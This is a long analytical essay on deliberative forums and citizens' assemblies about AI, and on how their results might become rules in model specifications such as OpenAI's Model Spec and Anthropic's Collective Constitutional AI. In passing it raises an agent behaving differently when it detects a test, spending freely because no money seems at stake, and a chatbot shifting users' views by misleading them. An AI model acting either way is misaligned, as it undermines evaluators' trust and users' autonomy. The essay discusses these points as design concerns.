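Meta's work with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, goes back to a 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, according to *Science and Technology*, a digest from Stanford's CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab.

In 2023 the partners held deliberations on chatbots with 1,545 people in four countries, while 1,108 others formed a control group (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). People who did not use chatbots were much less willing than users to let a chatbot be offensive. On this and other questions, users and non-users generally moved towards each other during deliberation.

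Companies hear about their products mostly from users, whose feedback alone would have made offensive chatbots look more acceptable than they were to the wider public. But the gap between users and other people shrank once everyone had studied the issue, so part of it may have come from unfamiliarity with chatbots or with the arguments.

A second forum, in 2024, was about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip. About 900 people in five countries discussed how agents should interact with users and how far they should act on their own initiative. About 1,000 others served as a control group, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

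Individual answers collected before and after deliberation can also serve purposes the organisers did not plan. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses data from a Meta forum to judge how chatbots change their users' views. It assumes that deliberative polling, unlike manipulation, changes people's minds in a beneficial way, so the resulting shifts can serve as a standard of comparison. A joint text could not supply such data. However, a chatbot might push people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by misleading them, so a matching shift would not prove that its influence was harmless.

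The table lists the deliberative polls on AI that Stanford held with Meta and others. The margins of error are for a simple random sample with opinion evenly split. Where the table gives only a total for several countries, the margins are based on an equal share of that total in each country.

| Poll | Subject | Participants | Control group | Margin of error within each country or state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
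| Meta forum, 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 in four countries | 1,108 | About 5 points |
| Meta forum, 2024 | AI agents | About 900 in five countries | About 1,000 | About 7 points |
| National deliberation, October 2025 | Colorado's AI law | 202 nationally, 52 from Colorado | 273 and 67 | 7 points nationally, 14 in Colorado |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | AI agents | 503 in the United States and India | Not stated | About 6 points |
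| Meta forum on wearables | Devices such as smart glasses | 300 in the United States, 250 in India | Not stated | About 6 points |

These are minimum margins, because discussion makes the answers within a small group more alike.

### Six companies ask about AI agents

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India used Stanford's online platform to read a briefing, question experts and discuss AI agents in small groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as partners. The two guiding questions, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them.

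Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents had safeguards for privacy and user control, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent.

In both countries, participants preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture rather than agents with a standard design. They wanted an agent to ask about a user's norms rather than infer them from location or language. For example, an agent ordering lunch for a colleague's visit to Delhi would ask about dietary rules before choosing a restaurant. This gives developers a reason to make asking the default, but it leaves open how many questions users would tolerate before turning the feature off.

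Neither summary includes a percentage. "Participants expressed caution" could describe 55 percent of them or 95 percent, and a developer would probably treat those results differently. The main advantage of a deliberative poll is that it shows how opinion divides. Meta refers readers to the lab's full report for details, but anyone who relies on the summaries loses that advantage. Without figures, the findings read much like a group statement, except that Stanford and Meta chose the wording and the participants never approved it.

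Even a percentage for all 503 people would need careful interpretation, because it would combine Americans and Indians in whatever proportion the organisers had recruited them and would not represent the public of either country. A company that wants to know how an agent should behave in India needs the Indian figures, which have a wider margin of error.

In their published reactions, the companies were positive but did not mention any change to a product or policy. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already Cohere's "key focus areas". Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, said the forum showed how companies and researchers could work together to make agents responsive to users.

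The results may well have confirmed what the companies already planned, and outsiders cannot tell whether different results would have changed those plans. A company could make this clearer by publishing, before the forum, its options and the decision each result would support. By comparison, OpenAI named parts of its Model Spec that it changed after its 2025 survey.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader scope. No results seem to be public yet. A list in *Understanding AI Adoption*, the lab's call for papers for a July 2026 symposium, includes the 2025 forum but not the 2026 one.

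Stanford and Meta have also held a poll on wearable AI devices. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that participants in both the United States and India most strongly supported letting users control when a device processes its surroundings or records data. Americans generally wanted individuals to decide how to use wearables in public, while Indians had a "slight preference" for government rules. With 250 Indian participants, a majority of 53 percent would be well within the margin of error, so that finding alone would not justify building a different product for India.

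Participants also broadly supported AI agents that respond to emotional cues. A device needs permission to listen before it can respond to a user's tone of voice, so this wish can conflict with the demand for control. Many people may want both, with a switch to turn listening off. To find out, the organisers would have to count how many people supported both proposals and ask whether listening should be on or off by default.

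### A national poll on a changing law

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked Americans about regulation instead of product design. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that participants considered proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act. This law covers predictive algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job or a flat, but not chatbots and other generative systems. Participants discussed work, health care, housing, consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use predictive algorithms.

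The lab's summary describes the poll's design but gives no results. The 52 participants from Colorado are too few for precise estimates. If true support among informed Coloradans were 50 percent, a sample of that size could easily show anything from 36 to 64 percent. Comparing the participants with the 67 people in Colorado's control group is even less precise, since the two groups' final percentages could differ by as much as 18 points by chance. Tracking how the same people's views changed is a more sensitive test, but it can reliably detect only fairly large effects.

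Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one in 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the original act had been challenged in court on constitutional grounds, and the federal government had criticized such laws. A court suspended enforcement because a working group's bill was likely to replace the act, and that bill became the basis of the new law.

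Legislators have limited use for answers about provisions that no longer exist, but answers about underlying values, such as whether a rejected job applicant deserves an explanation, stay useful for longer. A questionnaire on a fast-moving subject therefore needs to ask about values as well as specific provisions. An AI company's poll needs the same mix, because the company may redesign a feature before the results are ready.

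In December 2025 the lab also co-hosted a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI. The Hoover Institution reports that two members of Congress were among the fifty people who attended. This gave the organisers some contact with lawmakers, but regulators were much more directly involved in the Texas electricity polls.

### An assembly in Snohomish County

In 2025 journalists in Washington State reported that local officials had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The council of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, then passed a resolution supporting a citizens' assembly on how the county government should use AI. The Swiss assembly had met the year before, and the People's Panel on AI in Britain and a Belgian citizens' panel had met earlier still, though Jillian Youngblood, who directs the organising group, Civic Genius, knew of no previous assembly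 on the subject.

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that Civic Genius, part of the League, mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the organisers also hand-delivered about 250 to social services and care providers to reach people who might have no permanent address. Each member received $500, and the organisers provided child care. Members worked for around 40 hours over three weekends in May and June 2026.

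The most detailed account is KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Members first heard from experts and studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence plate cameras and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. On the second weekend, they wrote proposals and posted them on the walls, where others commented on attached notes.

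One group wanted the county to drop any AI system that an audit found to have an error rate above 15 percent. Other members thought this was too high and suggested a limit closer to 5 percent. Drafting let the participants propose a rule that the organisers might not have thought to ask about, but a survey would better measure how many people preferred each threshold. Both the rule and the survey would need to define "error", because a wrong word in a translated leaflet does less harm than a wrongly refused benefit.

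On the last weekend, members voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed at least 80 percent support to pass, and 35 did. Members wanted the county to:

- make sure that humans always take the final decision;
- tell residents when they are communicating with an AI system;
- disclose the use of AI in replies to residents' emails;
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks;
- set up a human oversight board of independent technical experts, residents and county employees.

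The board would classify AI systems by risk and plan how to audit them. Unlike a single survey, it could address issues that new systems will raise and that the assembly had no time to discuss. However, creating the board would also pass many of the hardest decisions to people the assembly did not choose.

#### One vote short

A proposal to use AI "as a tool for employees" and not to replace "an entire department or position class" received 79 percent of the vote and failed. If 29 members voted, as journalists' accounts suggest, 23 supported it and one more vote would have been enough. The League and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement of a discussion about the project, gives the membership as 40. But no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79 percent, so 40 is probably the number the organisers planned for or first recruited.

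In a small forum with a high threshold, much can depend on one person, as this vote shows. The result does not explain why six people withheld their support. Some may have wanted to let the county automate whole departments, while others may have wanted to protect individual jobs as well. Jessica Rhodes, a member who described herself as "very against AI", told reporters that the county could not justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that did their work, but the proposal would not have required that. A brief explanation of the vote from each side would have helped the council.

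The final report also included several dozen proposals that more than half but fewer than 80 percent of members supported. It described them as having "broad support". Readers can therefore see that the limit on replacing staff nearly passed, which a list of only the 35 successful recommendations would not have shown.

The labels have since become confused. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) uses "broad support" in its standfirst for the 35 recommendations that passed, while New America describes the same 35 as having "strong consensus". Consensus here means a large majority, and up to five of the 29 members could have rejected any given recommendation. Publishing the vote count beside each sentence would be clearer than any of these labels.

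#### Dissent and the council's answer

Rhodes and a few others wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering the group back to the assigned subject. The dissatisfied members wrote environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and after some discussion the facilitators agreed to publish them as an appendix.

The appendix resembled a minority report, although its writers were objecting to the limits of the agenda rather than to a recommendation the assembly had adopted. Only a few people wrote it, so readers cannot tell how many others would have agreed. The facilitators could have put its proposals to the same anonymous vote, perhaps in a separate category for matters outside the council's direct control.

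The council had promised in advance to receive the recommendations and respond to them, but not to adopt them. Assembly members presented the report on 8 July 2026. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Councilmember Jared Mead said that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it merely filed the report away. Richmond reports that the council recognised the assembly's work soon afterwards, though recognition commits it to very little. A more useful response would address each of the 35 recommendations and give a reason for each refusal.

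The Swiss assembly had a less direct link to government. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with researchers at the University of Geneva. Residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in person for four full days to write proposals for political authorities and the wider community. The organisers said the panel was as diverse and representative as practical constraints allowed, a more careful claim than most forums make. They also surveyed people in the region beforehand. Such a survey lets readers compare the panel's concerns with those of people who had not deliberated, but it cannot show whether those people would have supported the panel's proposals.

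### Who has the final say over an AI system?

The Industry-Wide Forum and the Snohomish assembly reached conclusions about human control that sound alike but would lead a developer to build different things.

| | Industry-Wide Forum | Snohomish County assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | People are more open to agents handling high-risk tasks if there are safeguards such as final approval | The county should ensure that humans always make the final decision |
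| Who is in control | The user for whom the agent is acting | A person responsible for the county's decision |
| Easier cases | People favour agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks | "Always" allows no exceptions |
| Published support | A description in words | At least 80 percent of members |

Suppose a developer sells a personal agent that helps people apply for rent assistance and a system that helps county staff assess the applications. The survey finding suggests that the personal agent should show the applicant the completed form and ask for approval before sending it. The finding gives no guidance on whether the county's system may reject the application, because the applicant's approval cannot settle that.

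The assembly's recommendation requires a person to make the decision. But a staff member could approve 200 of the system's suggestions a day without opening any files, which would satisfy the wording but probably defeat its purpose. The developer would still have to find out whether members wanted a person to read each application or only to be accountable for the result.

The word "always" is also a problem in minor cases. The survey finding suggests that most people would be happy to let an agent move an appointment from Tuesday to Wednesday when an applicant asks. But the assembly's rule, read literally, would require a member of staff to confirm the change.

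Mehr Demokratie summarises the recommendation more narrowly, as a rule that AI systems alone should not make decisions affecting people's rights or benefits. Under that rule, the system could move the appointment without help. The developer needs the exact text members voted on, since two fair summaries can lead to different products. This is a smaller problem for a survey if its organisers publish the wording of each question along with the percentages.

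A developer could start with the assembly's rule and survey a larger group about a range of cases, from moving an appointment to refusing a benefit. The results would show where people want human approval and how many want it. The survey would test a principle that ordinary people wrote and add the detail that their short sentence needs.

The two forums agreed more closely on disclosure. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum consistently wanted to know when they were interacting with an AI agent. The assembly considered barring staff from using AI for emails, but instead asked the county to tell residents when it used AI. For developers, this is useful evidence that people who had discussed a stricter rule could accept a milder one. Agreement between two differently organised forums is more persuasive than either result alone, although both groups consisted of people willing to spend hours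 discussing AI.

### Sponsors and agendas

A company that helps run a forum on its own products has an interest in the outcome. This issue extends beyond Meta. The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects* introduces a technical paper by Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr on projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned. They examine each project's purpose as well as its outcome. The purpose matters because a sponsor can influence a forum most easily by choosing what it discusses.

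The guiding questions of the Industry-Wide Forum assume that companies will build AI agents and people will use them. Participants could express caution about particular uses, but anyone who thought a company should pay for its agent's mistakes could record that view only if the questionnaire asked about it. The questions suit a company deciding how to design a product but are less useful for finding out which uses of AI the public thinks governments should forbid.

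The organisers had outside reviewers check the briefing for balance. The reviewers were researchers at two Indian institutions and two non-profit organisations, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, and some of them also answered participants' questions. However, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* also names the Collective Intelligence Project as an adviser to the group of companies.

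The Collective Intelligence Project does not fully share the companies' outlook. It argues in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that AI laboratories should not be the only ones to decide how agents develop. But the Project helped to plan the forum, so it is not a fully independent judge of the briefing. A critic who had no part in the planning would be a better check, especially on what the briefing left out.

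Governments also have interests. Snohomish County, for example, asked residents to judge its own use of AI after it had already bought several systems. One member asked, in somewhat stronger language, why they were there if the county was already using it. Youngblood said the facilitators had to keep to the assigned question and to matters the county controlled directly. This restriction made the recommendations more practical, but it also excluded much of the debate about data centres, which some members considered the most important issue.

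The county kept its staff away from the assembly to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the people who would have to carry out their recommendations. Councilmember Nate Nehring had wanted the IT department to take part. Inviting staff as witnesses, on the same panel as critics of the county's systems, would have given members the staff's information and let each side answer the other.

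Other speakers with interests of their own included leaders of AI companies and a city councillor who also worked for the computer manufacturer Dell. One of the journalists whose reporting had prompted the assembly also spoke, so some of the best coverage comes from a news organisation that was involved in the event.

A role-playing exercise may have influenced members as much as any speaker. In one scene, they acted out an emergency call in which an AI operator failed to understand that someone was having a heart attack. The exercise was meant to help them see other people's perspectives, and they based proposals on the experience. But in Snohomish County, human operators still answer emergency calls, and AI only suggests questions. A scene in which the software helped an operator notice a symptom would have made the exercise more balanced.

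Both designs therefore let sponsors control the agenda, but assembly members have more opportunity to resist that control, as Rhodes and her allies did with their appendix.

### Two proposals for international assemblies

In September 2026, two campaigners for citizens' assemblies proposed one on how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI systems. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, starts from the recent agreement among the heads of leading laboratories that development may be moving too fast. Laboratories and governments still hesitate to slow down because each fears that its rivals will race ahead.

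Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They would all prefer a share of the stag, and go after a hare only because they fear someone else will do so first.

Suppose that slowing down together is worth 3 to each of two laboratories, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a laboratory thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, which is better than racing only if *p* is above two-thirds. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be worth more even if the rival were certain to slow down. If the stag hunt is the right model, the laboratories need grounds for mutual trust more than they need a punishment for racing.

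Landemore and Tang say this trust requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by a laboratory, using risk thresholds the laboratory defined, could reassure a competitor or a foreign government. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of laboratories and governments.

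Such an assembly would need to adopt a collective result, because reporting only a range of private opinions would not give anyone much assurance. It should still publish its vote. A finding that passed by 52 to 48 percent would do little to convince a suspicious government. The members would also depend on technical evaluators to learn what was happening inside the laboratories, so the assembly could add public trust to verification but could not replace it. A government that fears losing a race may also disregard a request to slow down, even if the assembly's members were chosen fairly by lottery.

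The Citizens' Track is a campaign to give the public a regular part in international decisions about AI. Its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 6 July, when the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI governance. According to *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026), the plan combines public involvement in global institutions with assemblies that communities organise themselves. A "docking point" would connect the two, so that local conclusions reach international negotiators and the negotiators can respond.

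The campaign is still preparing the parts of this system. In September, Citizens' Track on AI held or scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, but their support does not oblige any government to listen.

The docking point will be hard to design if every community writes its own recommendations. Assemblies in Nairobi and Manchester might use the same word for different policies, and whoever merged their texts would have considerable power over the result. The organisers could reduce that power by confidentially asking members of every assembly the same few questions and publishing the answers beside the local texts. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, the introduction to an interview with Tang, Kevin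 Frazier (2026) writes that ordinary polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals for regulating AI. The shared questions would show how widely people held a view, while each community's own text could explain what it wanted and why.

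## Turning forum results into written rules for an AI model

Suppose a company that builds a personal AI agent asks a deliberative forum when the agent should get the user's approval before buying something. After discussion, 58 percent of participants want it to ask before every purchase, 30 percent only above a price limit, and 12 percent never. These figures are invented, but real opinion also leans towards caution. When the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than 1,000 people about high-stakes tasks such as handling money, about eight in ten preferred AI systems that ask before acting, even if that makes them slower.

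Before the agent can act on the three percentages, the company has to choose how much support a rule needs, word the rule, rank it against other rules and decide on exceptions. It then has to train the model and check its behaviour. Participants may never have discussed some of these choices.

### How much support is enough?

A proposal that the agent ask before every purchase passes under a simple majority but fails under the 80 percent threshold that the Snohomish County assembly used. But people who want a price limit want the agent to ask about anything above it, so support for asking rises with the price.

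Suppose the organisers had asked these people to name their limit, and 12 percent of all participants had chosen $20, another 12 percent $100 and 6 percent $500. The share who want the agent to ask about a particular purchase would then be 58 percent plus the percentage whose limit is below the price.

| Price of the purchase | Share who want the agent to ask |
|---|---|
| $10 | 58% |
| $50 | 70% |
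| $200 | 82% |
| $600 | 88% |

An 80 percent threshold would therefore support a rule that the agent must ask above $100. For cheaper purchases, neither asking nor buying without approval has enough support, so the outcome depends on the default, meaning what the agent does when no proposal passes. The majority prefers asking, so a default of buying would give the minority its way. The forum should choose the default before anyone votes, because otherwise the company will choose it afterwards, when it knows which side each default favours.

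The right threshold also depends on whether users can switch the rule off. If any user can, a bare majority may be enough, since the minority can opt out in a moment. If nobody can, the rule needs broader support or a stronger reason, such as protecting other people.

### Wording, rank and exceptions

An agent told to "ask before every purchase" still has to decide what counts as a purchase, such as a free trial that becomes a paid subscription after a month. A user who says "get everything for dinner" may mean to approve the whole basket, or may expect to approve each item. If the rule applies only to purchases over $100, the agent could order two $60 items separately without asking.

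A broader principle, such as "treat the user's money with care", would apply to all these cases without settling any of them. *C3AI* (2025) cites experiments by Kundu and colleagues in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, but specific principles were better for steering the details of behaviour. When to ask about a purchase is a detail, so the company probably needs a specific rule, with the general principle as a guide for cases the rule does not cover.

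The company must then decide which instructions can override the rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to determine how a model should prioritise and reconcile conflicting instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, in the current version, root-level instructions come only from the Model Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that can be overridden implicitly.

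At root level, the purchase rule would bind the 42 percent who voted against it. At user level, those voters could tell the agent to stop asking. As a guideline, the agent might set the rule aside if a user merely sounded impatient, which many of the 58 percent who voted for it would dislike. The company must also decide what power to give the developers who build shopping apps on its model, because a shop earns more when customers have fewer chances to reconsider.

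Exceptions raise similar problems. The last seat on a train may sell out while the user is asleep. A subscription the user approved last year may renew at a slightly higher price. Someone who has asked the agent for help with a gambling problem may need it to refuse some purchases even if they approve them. Participants who voted for "every purchase" have not agreed to any of these exceptions, and each one the company adds weakens its claim to be carrying out their decision.

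### Three specifications from one result

The company could write the majority's choice into its specification, make that choice a default that users can change, or ask an assembly to draft a rule with reasons. The table applies each option to a user who has approved a budget for small purchases and, if the agent has a price limit setting, set it to $50.

| | Majority rule | Default with user settings | Assembly's reasoned text |
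|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | Ask before every purchase. | Ask before every purchase unless the user has set a price limit or turned approval off. | Ask before spending, because the money is the user's and some purchases are hard to undo. Small, refundable purchases within an approved budget need no further approval. |
| **Toothpaste for $8, refundable** | Asks | Buys | Buys |
| **Concert ticket for $40, no refunds** | Asks | Buys | Asks |
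| **Free trial that becomes a paid subscription** | Unclear | Unclear | Probably asks, because of the reasons given |

The majority rule is easy to test, but it leaves out what 42 percent of participants wanted and doesn't show how many they were. Even the majority may not get what it wanted, because a user who has to approve 40 purchases a week may start approving them without reading them, and the agent's questions would then no longer protect anyone.

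User settings give most people the behaviour they prefer, provided they find the setting. Many will not look for it, so the default still matters a lot. A setting also gives people what they voted for only if they were voting on what they want for themselves. Some of the 58 percent may have meant that no agent should spend money without approval, for example because teenagers use their parents' cards, or because they know they would turn the approval questions off and regret it.

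The assembly's reasons help the agent deal with the free trial, even if no one mentioned it. But the assembly's text contains no percentages, and the 12 percent who never want the agent to ask might not recognise their view in it. "Small" could also mean $10 or $100. A company with both results could use the assembly's reasons and the survey's figure.

### Training the agent and checking it

To train the agent, the company can turn the rule into example tasks that show both right and wrong behaviour, and reward the model for following the rule. The company must then test the agent on tasks that did not appear in training, and measure both how often it buys without a required approval and how often it asks when the user has already given permission. The second measure is needed because an agent that asks about everything would score perfectly on the first.

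The tests also have to resemble real shopping. An agent that detects it is in a simulation might spend more freely because no money is at stake. Mowshowitz quotes a new root-level rule in OpenAI's specification that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported early results in which its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system had the previous May. It planned to add harder cases to its tests, including some that neither the models nor the specification handled well. Such cases are worth sending back to a forum, because a model may fail a test when the rule itself is unclear. More training can fix a model that breaks a clear rule, but if the rule is unclear, someone has to decide what the participants would have wanted.

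### How a model can reflect disagreement

A single rule for everyone is only one way to use a divided result. AI researchers call representing diverse human values in AI development "pluralistic alignment", a term Anthis and colleagues take from Sorensen and colleagues (2024). Depending on the task, a model can present the range of reasonable views, adapt to the user, or match the distribution of opinion in a population.

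**Presenting the range** suits questions people ask the model. If a user asks whether agents should spend money freely, the model could give the main positions and the reasons for each. An assembly's discussion is a good source for these reasons, and a survey shows how common each position is. The developer also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and their popularity can't settle that. This approach doesn't help with actions, because an agent at a checkout must either ask the user or buy.

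**Adapting to the user** does work for actions. The agent can follow a setting, or infer from past conversations that someone dislikes interruptions. Inference saves the user effort but can be wrong, and participants in the Industry-Wide Forum preferred agents to ask about their norms. Adaptation may also fade during a long exchange. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's leanings as they debated. Adaptation is also a poor approach when the user's choice affects others. For example, an agent that adapts to a landlord's prejudices when choosing tenants serves the landlord at the tenants' expense.

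**Matching the distribution** means that if someone put the question to the model many times, 58 percent of its answers would favour asking every time, 30 percent a limit and 12 percent no approval. A researcher who wants to predict survey results could use such a model. It would be absurd for a shopper, because the agent would ask for approval before some purchases and not others, with no reason for the difference. The developer also has to choose whose distribution to match, since it could differ between India and the United States. The developer would need individual answers to find that distribution, because a joint text doesn't contain one.

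### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used public input to train a model. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The excluded people might have had distinctive worries about the technology, and a briefing could have prepared them to take part.

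Participants used Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Participants saw one another's statements but did not discuss them in a group or question experts, and they could not ask what a writer meant or answer an objection. The result therefore combines individual votes on statements that participants wrote. They had more control over the agenda than in a deliberative poll but much less chance to reconsider their views.

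The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly worded to understand, which left 275. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity as irrelevant, because the model had no way to do so. An agent with access to email could do it today, so the statement would now raise a serious question.

#### Agreement across opinion groups

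Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by "group-aware consensus":

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with statement *s*. If there are more groups, the formula multiplies all their probabilities. A score of 1 means everyone in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means at least one group has no supporters.

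Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723.

| | Group A | Group B | All participants | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 60% | 86.6% | 0.59 | Rejected |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Accepted |

Statement 1 has slightly more supporters but fails because group B is divided over it. The score therefore gives a small group some protection against a large one.

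*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern the model. This is true for minorities that the software does not recognise as groups. Suppose 5 percent of people in each of two groups have a disability, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

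A statement also needs more support to pass when there are more groups. If every group supports it equally, it needs 85 percent support with two groups and 90 percent with three. The researchers set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepting the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. They wanted the two documents to be comparable, and thought training was more likely to work if the lengths were similar.

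#### From statements to a model

Three researchers independently merged similar statements and resolved their differences by consensus. They turned each statement into an instruction for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

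The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models performed about equally well on tests of general knowledge and grade-school maths. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. When people compared the two models, their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. They rated the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly higher for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 of 100 comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

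Some individual answers differed more clearly. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the scientific consensus, while the other refused to answer. But on political questions, the public model more often declined to give opinions. The researchers think this is why its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of American opinion, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. A constitution from a representative sample thus produced a model that matched the population's distribution of views less closely, apparently because the sample wanted the model to be impartial.

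The experiment showed that public input can change a model without reducing its general abilities. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the public's principles, so the experiment did not show that it did. In early 2025, *C3AI* still listed as an open question how closely such models follow a particular principle.

Huang and colleagues also found low polarization, with participants mostly agreeing about how a chatbot should behave. This is encouraging, but few people would vote against respect or honesty. The researchers also accept that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. The process gave every principle equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. The researchers suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, asking them to judge particular cases and letting them deliberate.

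### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's 2025 survey took nearly the opposite approach, since participants judged examples and never saw the rules. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. Three of the responses were meant to cover different realistic opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants also explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added criteria of their own.

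OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the spec. People's rankings matched the model's about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the text itself matched public opinion. OpenAI notes that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the specification. A principle such as fulfilling requests from across the opinion spectrum has several plausible interpretations, and the model could have used the one people tend to like.

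OpenAI then inferred rules from the rankings in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher realised that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But a researcher could not read every response from a much larger group.

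Neither approach included asking participants whether they agreed with the proposed rules. Someone who preferred a frank answer about one conspiracy theory may not want a general rule in favour of frankness. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, and a forum that met again could solve it by voting on the draft rules.

OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions after considering safety policy, product plans and risks that participants could not have seen in a single conversation, such as a permissive rule being used for mass political persuasion. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says proposals are less likely to succeed the higher they would rank in the chain of command. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults that users could often change, and the least over limits that no user can remove.

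### The October 2026 revision and newer methods

OpenAI's new specification makes the model rely more on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what a user wants. The specification also adds defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms.

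The duty to control and communicate side effects, the consequences of an action beyond what the user asked for, used to be a root-level rule and is now a user-level principle. In the purchase case, a user can therefore tell an agent to stop reporting minor extra costs. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus that it has no practical effect, given what users could already do.

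The revised text also addresses what a model should do when it thinks a user is making a mistake. The model can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's later decision as one the user has already made. A developer could apply the same standard to a forum. If a model predicts that participants would accept an exception for train tickets, that prediction is a useful guess, but the participants have not yet agreed to the exception.

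Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. A divided forum could supply better ones. To use a purchase on which participants split 58 to 42, the writers would have to say which consideration should win and why.

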